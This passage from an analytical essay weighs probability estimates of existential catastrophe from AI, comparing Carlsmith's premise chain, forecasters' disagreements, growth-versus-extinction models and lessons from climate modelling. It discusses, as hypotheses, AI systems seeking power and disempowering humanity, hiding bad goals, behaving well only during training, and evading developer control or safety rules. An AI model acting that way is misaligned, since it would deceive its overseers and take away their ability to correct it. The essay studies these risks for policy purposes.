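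The superforecasters thought that powerful AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, and that alignment would be harder. They were more optimistic about what would happen next, perhaps because they expected people to notice and correct failures. They also gave the last premise a probability of only 40%, though Carlsmith considers it largely a question of ethics. Replacing that figure with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards their view, because their written arguments weren't very persuasive and their accuracy on such distant questions is unproven.

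The last two rows of the table show a problem with the method. The superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their answers, and Kokotajlo's is one and a half times the product. A product of medians doesn't have to equal the median overall estimate, which could explain some of the superforecasters' gap, but Kokotajlo is one person, so it can't explain his. When people judge a long series of steps one at a time, they may forget to assume that every earlier step has already happened. In a world where AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, for example, governments have probably already shown they respond badly.

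The AI researcher Nate Soares thinks the chain should run the other way, listing the things that must go right for humanity to survive. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he calls 5% "much too low". If six things had to go right, each with an 80% chance, humanity's chance of survival would be 26%. Both ways of dividing the question are logically valid and should give the same answer, but people tend to avoid extreme probabilities for single steps. This lowers the estimated risk when the steps lead to catastrophe and raises it when they lead to survival.

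### Why the alignment premise is so disputed

Thorstad (2026) has since explained the case against the third and fourth premises in more detail, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad argues that both depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help most people, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

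This is a good objection to treating the first claim as proof of the third. It gives much less support to a probability of 0.1%, because a weak argument for a danger doesn't show that the danger is small. Thorstad also argues against a claim about a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that *some* systems seek power.

Part of Thorstad's evidence is that current language models understand morality well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a system can describe the right action without reliably taking it, and Thorstad accepts that a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them.

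### Fault trees and influence diagrams

Carlsmith's chain describes one route, and Carlsmith notes that there are many other reasons to worry about AI. Engineers who have to combine several routes to an accident use a fault tree. It starts with the accident and works backwards through "and" gates, where every cause must occur, and "or" gates, where one is enough. For independent causes, an "and" gate multiplies the probabilities, and an "or" gate gives

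$$ P(A \text{ or } B) = 1 - (1 - P(A))(1 - P(B))$$

Adding a second, independent route with a 5% chance to Carlsmith's 5% would raise the total to 9.75%.

In 2016, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The events in the tree come from published arguments and include both features of the AI and decisions by the people developing and managing it. Barrett and Baum also used influence diagrams, which add possible interventions and show which events each would make less likely. This is more useful to a government than a single probability. But neither the tree nor the diagrams supply the probabilities of the events, and the simple formulas for combining those probabilities fail when the causes aren't independent.

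Combining different people's arguments can also fail before anyone estimates any numbers. Chrisman and co-authors, who built a model of AI risk in 2023, found that the arguments rest on incompatible frameworks. The superforecasters, for example, put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40%, but the chance of Carlsmith's powerful planning systems by the same year at 80%. Both answers could be right because the definitions differ, but anyone who used one in a model built around the other could be off by a factor of two.

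### Growth against extinction

None of these estimates shows how much risk would be worth taking. *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, addresses that question by adding a chance of extinction to a growth model. In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance that everybody dies. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained.

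Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI gains 10% of a year's consumption and puts 1% of *v* at risk, so it is worth continuing as long as

$$v < \frac{0.10}{0.01} = 10$$

Jones starts *v* at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on φ, the elasticity of marginal utility. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, then

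$$v = \left(6 + \frac{1}{\varphi - 1}\right)c^{\,\varphi - 1} - \frac{1}{\varphi - 1}$$

or 6 + ln *c* if φ is 1. Solving for the point where *v* reaches 10 gives the first three results in the table. The last column applies the same utility function to a different choice, a single gamble in which the survivors get unlimited consumption.

| φ | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Largest single risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
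|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | Anything below 100% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 times | 8% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% | 8% |

The acceptable level of risk therefore depends heavily on the curvature of utility, φ. If φ is 1, well-being rises without limit as consumption grows, and people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If φ is higher, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount to well-being. All four values of φ are within the range that specialists gave in the survey on climate discounting, where the median was 1. GATE does not include risk, but it uses a φ of 1.45, an ethical assumption that would largely determine how much risk its planner should accept if the model included any.

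If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit on *v* falls from 10 to 5. Since *v* starts at 6, society should then never use the AI, whatever the value of φ.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner asked a similar question in 2025 and found that a planner should be far more cautious. With growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and an elasticity of 1.5, the planner would accept an extinction risk of only about 0.0028%, or 1 in 36,000. In the table, the acceptable risk at the same elasticity is 8%, so the elasticity can't explain the difference between the two models. The difference probably comes from the badness assigned to extinction in each, which is as much a judgement about values as the elasticity is.

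These calculations treat AI mainly as a source of consumption. Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. The acceptable risk is then much higher, because society is weighing lives lost against lives extended, and the curvature of utility from consumption matters less.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this further in a 2026 paper on the best time to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and would live another 1,400 if it arrived safely and cured ageing. Counting only years of life, they should accept any risk of immediate death up to 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Waiting can still be worthwhile if the risk is falling quickly, because a short delay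 loses few of those years.

The conclusion changes if future generations also count. A delay would deprive some people alive today of their chance of a much longer life, but extinction would prevent every later life. Someone who gives those later lives full weight could reject a risk of extinction far below 1% if waiting would reduce it.

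## Do the lessons of the climate dispute carry over to AI risk?

The climate dispute shows that an integrated model can give a precise total that depends mostly on inputs nobody can check. It also shows that outsiders can find and fix mistakes once a model's makers have written their assumptions down as equations. Whether these lessons apply to AI risk depends on how closely AI risk models resemble climate IAMs, and the two differ in several important ways.

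### What climate modellers have and AI modellers lack

Climate scientists could audit DICE's carbon cycle because they could compare it with larger models built on well-tested physics. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give asteroids as another case where physics makes it possible to estimate a probability. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide.

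Researchers can measure computing power fairly well, but no known law connects the number of operations to what an AI system will try to do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers fit a system's parameters to data, so they have no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour. This weakens the precedent, because the part of DICE that specialists repaired most convincingly has no counterpart in a model of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities is more like DICE's damage function on its own.

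The parts of AI risk also lack agreed definitions, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same for a chemist and an economist. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists overviews that divide AI catastrophe into two, three, four or six kinds, and calls the categories "fairly subjective". The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. Suppose companies deploy 50 powerful systems, each with an independent 5% chance of having harmful aims. The chance that at least one has them is 92%. Two specialists who agreed about every system could therefore answer "5%" and "92%" when asked how likely AI is to be misaligned. This ambiguity makes it harder to combine people's estimates, but it makes formal modelling more useful, because modellers have to specify which question they are answering.

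Forecasters have no repeated data on catastrophes either. They have looked for parallels in the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. Climate is a fairly close precedent here, because nobody has observed the world economy at 3°C of warming, and economists' estimates of the damage range from about 3% of output to 53%. We should expect estimates for AI to vary at least as widely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios so far, but advises policymakers to treat this as a baseline for monitoring and not as an upper limit on the risk.

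Forecasts about AI can also change what happens. If a forecast of a 10% risk persuades governments to act and the risk falls to 2%, a decade without a catastrophe will make the forecaster look alarmist even if the 10% was right. Climate forecasters have this problem too, but they can project emissions without any climate policy and compare policies with that baseline. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline. Companies try to make their systems controllable even without a policy, because customers want products that do what they are told. This seriously weakens the precedent, because a single probability of catastrophe doesn't show how much any policy would reduce the risk. Modellers would have to compare two specified policies with each other.

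The choice of discount rate matters less for AI risk than for climate change, because some experts expect dangerous AI within years, while the worst climate damage is decades or centuries away. Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% multiplies the carbon price in DICE-2023 by 15, but it multiplies the weight of a loss ten years away by only 1.5. The rate becomes important again if the loss from extinction includes the people who would never be born. If every future year contained the same total well-being, the whole future would be worth about 1,000 present years at a pure rate of time preference of 0.1%, and about 67 at 1.5%.

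### What AI forecasters can test

AI forecasters can discover their mistakes much sooner than climate modellers can. Nordhaus waited more than 20 years to compare the 1992 version of DICE with the world of 2015. Epoch AI's forecast of when AI systems would manage day-long tasks took only months to check. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting such milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones.

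However, questions that are clear enough to score may be too narrow to matter. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that forecast but think that exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

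Researchers can also experiment on AI systems in ways they cannot experiment on the planet. They can run the same system thousands of times, changing one instruction at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) relates Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, including that some systems will be able to distinguish training from use. Researchers can test for this ability, which matters because a system that has it could behave well only during training.

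Touzet and colleagues describe a study that connects a language model's test results to the danger of cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks and estimated, for each level of difficulty, how likely attackers would be to complete one step of a cyberattack if they had a model that could solve tasks at that level. Touzet and colleagues stress that a test score on its own measures only a source of risk, because the harm also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how well it is defended.

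These advantages strengthen the case for building models of AI, since their makers could correct them faster than Nordhaus corrected DICE. But people may learn little from a forecast that comes true, as with DICE's 1992 forecast of carbon dioxide. Better forecasts of AI progress also wouldn't settle the disagreement between two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Kokotajlo and Thorstad.

The most useful tests are those for which rival models make different predictions. Suppose one model gives a 30% chance that an AI system will evade its developer's control for at least a day during the next year, and another gives 3%. If a system does so, the odds in favour of the first model rise tenfold. If none does, the odds are multiplied by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72. Five years without such an event would reduce the odds to about a fifth of their starting value, if each model's forecast stayed the same every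 year. Those years would be weaker evidence if later systems were much more capable, or better at hiding what they did.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. Forecasters could justify a probability of extinction with past cases, a reliable theory or their own record. They have no past cases or reliable theory, and a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence that they can forecast an event so different from an election.

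The estimates also vary enormously. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

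Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that ordinary scoring would reveal a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better on one standard score, and about a trillion on another.

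This thought experiment is less damaging than it looks, because researchers can examine the rare events separately. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if the 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none did. Researchers could therefore detect the exaggeration with a few hundred well-chosen questions. They still couldn't establish that someone who judges ordinary rare events well can also judge extinction, so the lack of comparable cases is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

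The main difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that governments can't avoid acting on some estimate, as the American fuel economy rules showed. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development. One reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk, but this is itself a forecast about the same unprecedented event.

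Some decisions need only a rough estimate of the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth up to $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 0.01% risk is worth up to $1,000 a person. Some spending on safety therefore looks worthwhile across most of the tournament's range, but a decision to stop AI development depends on which end of that range is right.

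But these sums are for removing the whole risk. A programme that removed a hundredth of a 0.01% risk would be worth only $10 a person, and nobody has measured how much of the risk any programme would remove. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore convincing for very costly restrictions and much weaker for cheap precautions. They come close to saying this, since they accept a lower standard of justification when less is at stake.

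### What other dangerous industries do

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the organisation SaferAI, want more quantitative estimates of AI risk. They compare risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They recommend that AI developers write out each path from hazard to harm and estimate how likely and severe it is. Where data are missing, specialists trained in judging probabilities would supply the estimates through a formal procedure. Independent experts would audit the result, and regulators would compare it with a level of risk set in advance.

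They also want developers to model how the steps depend on each other. One method is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table giving its probability for each combination of its causes. Such a table could record, for example, that governments fail to contain 10% of dangerous technologies in general but 50% of misaligned AI systems.

Their best evidence comes from the nuclear industry. A 1975 study of reactor safety was the first to systematically combine diagrams of possible accidents and estimate how likely those accidents were. Four years later, a combination of equipment failures and human errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island. The older method, which checked whether a reactor could survive a fixed list of severe accidents, had struggled to predict such combinations. But nuclear engineers can test components separately and use records of past failures, which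 AI developers mostly can't do.

Practice in the submarine industry supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests. Estimated probabilities can't be verified, so they don't count towards certification, though engineers sometimes use them to study new technology such as lithium-ion batteries.

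Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both approaches. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "must" be zero, and call for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe. This is more than other industries achieve. A reactor that passes a fixed set of tests can still have an accident that nobody thought to test for. Touzet and colleagues themselves say that a complete list of possible accidents is unworkable for AI, because general-purpose systems can behave in too many ways and can find ways around safety rules.

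Cybersecurity is probably a closer precedent than nuclear power or climate, because attackers adapt to new defences, many companies don't report breaches, and one failure can spread to other systems. Quantifying a risk doesn't ensure that people properly model how its causes depend on each other. FAIR, a leading method, converts cyber risk into an expected yearly loss in dollars, but its users often assume that the causes are independent and that extreme losses are very rare, which can make the worst cases look too mild.

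The strongest reply to Touzet and colleagues is that a formal procedure can improve how specialists express their beliefs but can't give them evidence they lack. Training in probability uses questions with known answers, so it is unclear whether the skill carries over to questions about extinction.

### Precaution without a probability

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, the legal scholars Wiener and Rowell (2025) draw lessons for AI from climate policy. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) makes a case for precaution that doesn't need a precise probability. It argues that the best reason to act early against rare catastrophes is people's inability to learn from experience, rather than their uncertainty. Doctors are also uncertain about a new medicine, but they can watch the first patients and withdraw it if it harms them.

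Wiener also observes that experts tend to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, while the public worries more about familiar dangers. Experts may worry more because they know more, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another explanation for AI, which is that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among others who believe the same.

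*Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Resources, 2026) applies Weitzman's argument about fat tails to AI. It argues that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies rules for AI companies, without giving a probability for it. Like Weitzman's comparison with house insurance, this is a reasonable case for doing something, but it doesn't show how much to do.

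Precaution has its own risks. Slowing AI down could delay new medicines or let a less careful developer take the lead. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) therefore recommends weighing several risks together and designing regulations that change as people learn. This is sensible but hard to combine with a purely precautionary approach, because comparing risks requires at least rough probabilities. And if nobody can learn from the catastrophe itself, regulators have to learn from smaller failures, which helps only if those failures resemble it.

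Climate policy also shows that cooperation is easier when scientists agree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol partly to a clear scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial help for poorer countries. Scientists have no such consensus on AI risk, so people would be using an integrated estimate to help create the agreement that the treaty's negotiators already had.

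### Replacing one premise at a time

When people disagree about a chain of probabilities, swapping the numbers shows which steps matter most. Hänsel and colleagues did something similar with the inputs of DICE. If we give each of Carlsmith's six premises a probability of 0.9, the product rises from 5% to 53%.

Measured in percentage points, each premise's contribution depends on the order of the changes. Raising the alignment premise from 0.40 to 0.9 adds 6 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes last. But it multiplies the product by 2.25 either way. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they give each premise a share that doesn't depend on the order:

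$$\text{share} = \frac{\ln(\text{new premise} / \text{old premise})}{\ln(\text{new product} / \text{old product})}$$

For the alignment premise, this is ln(2.25)/ln(10.3), or about 35%. The premise about loss of human power also started at 0.40, so it has the same share. The table shows the same calculation with the answers of Kokotajlo, the superforecasters and Thorstad in place of Carlsmith's.

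| Premise | All set to 0.9 | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 14% | 8% | −6% | −1% |
| 2. Incentives | 5% | 6% | −4% | 11% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 35% | 29% | −12% | 48% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 14% | 15% | 30% | 6% |
| 5. Loss of human power | 35% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 6. Catastrophe | −2% | 1% | 27% | 0% |
| Product, starting from 5% | 53% | 44% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |

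A negative share means the premise moved the product in the opposite direction from the total change. Some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

Loss of human power accounts for at least a third of every gap. Alignment difficulty explains almost half of the gap between Carlsmith and Thorstad but none of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, who thought alignment would be harder than Carlsmith did. Researchers trying to resolve this second disagreement would do better to study how companies and governments respond when AI systems fail.

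The calculation can't show who is right. It also allows one premise's probability to change without affecting the others, although someone who became more pessimistic about alignment would probably expect more high-impact failures too. And it can't reveal a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out. Carlsmith notes that AI systems could take power even if some of the premises were false, so the product of the probabilities is a lower bound on the risk that the premises imply.

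The number of premises also affects the estimate. A comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives the example of adding ten nearly certain premises, such as that no cosmic disaster destroys the universe first. If people cautiously gave each of them 99%, the estimate would fall by about a tenth for no good reason. Carlsmith also warns of the opposite mistake, where a very short list hides how many things have to happen.

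Combining the reviewers' answers raises another problem. Here are three ways to average Kokotajlo and Thorstad:

| Method | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| Average their two products | 22% |
| Average each premise, then multiply | 4% |
| Take the geometric mean of their products | 0.03% |

If the two are equally credible, 22% is the right figure for calculating an expected loss. Averaging each premise separately ignores that the same person gives the higher number every time, which is the same covariance problem as in the climate models. The geometric mean is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, not the probability of a catastrophe. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that ordinary averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and gives a best estimate of 1.6%. Bates also concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That could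 be true even if the average over all possible worlds were much higher, and a government deciding how much to spend on protection needs the average.

### When would it be reasonable to defer?

A minister who can't check all of an integrated estimate of AI risk would have better grounds for acting on it if specialists had reviewed each part. Carlsmith's reviewers each judged the whole chain of premises, but few people know both how AI systems learn and how governments handle disasters. The table suggests that how governments handle disasters matters at least as much as how AI systems learn, so people who study regulation and emergencies should review the premise about loss of human power.

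The modellers should also state how the parts depend on each other. One check is to ask each person for the total both directly and step by step, and to explain any gap like the one in Kokotajlo's answers.

Users should be able to make the value judgments themselves. Carlsmith considers permanent human disempowerment a clearer outcome than existential catastrophe. Estimating the probability of disempowerment instead leaves out his last premise, which is largely ethical, and gives 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. Users could then decide how bad disempowerment would be and how much weight to give future generations.

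Another safeguard is to compare models with different structures, as Morgan did with versions of ICAM. For AI, modellers could compare Carlsmith's chain, Soares's list of things that must go right, and a fault tree with several routes to catastrophe. If a policy looked good in every model, a government could adopt it without deciding which model was correct. The modellers would have to build the models separately, because agreement between models that share the same assumptions is weak evidence for a policy.

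Finally, the modellers should publish forecasts of intermediate events on which the structures disagree, and give less weight to structures that forecast badly. No AI model discussed here meets all of these conditions. Even one that did would be hard to test on the most important premise in the table, because humanity can permanently lose power only once. Researchers could still record how quickly companies and governments detect and contain smaller failures, which would provide some evidence about how they would handle a large one.
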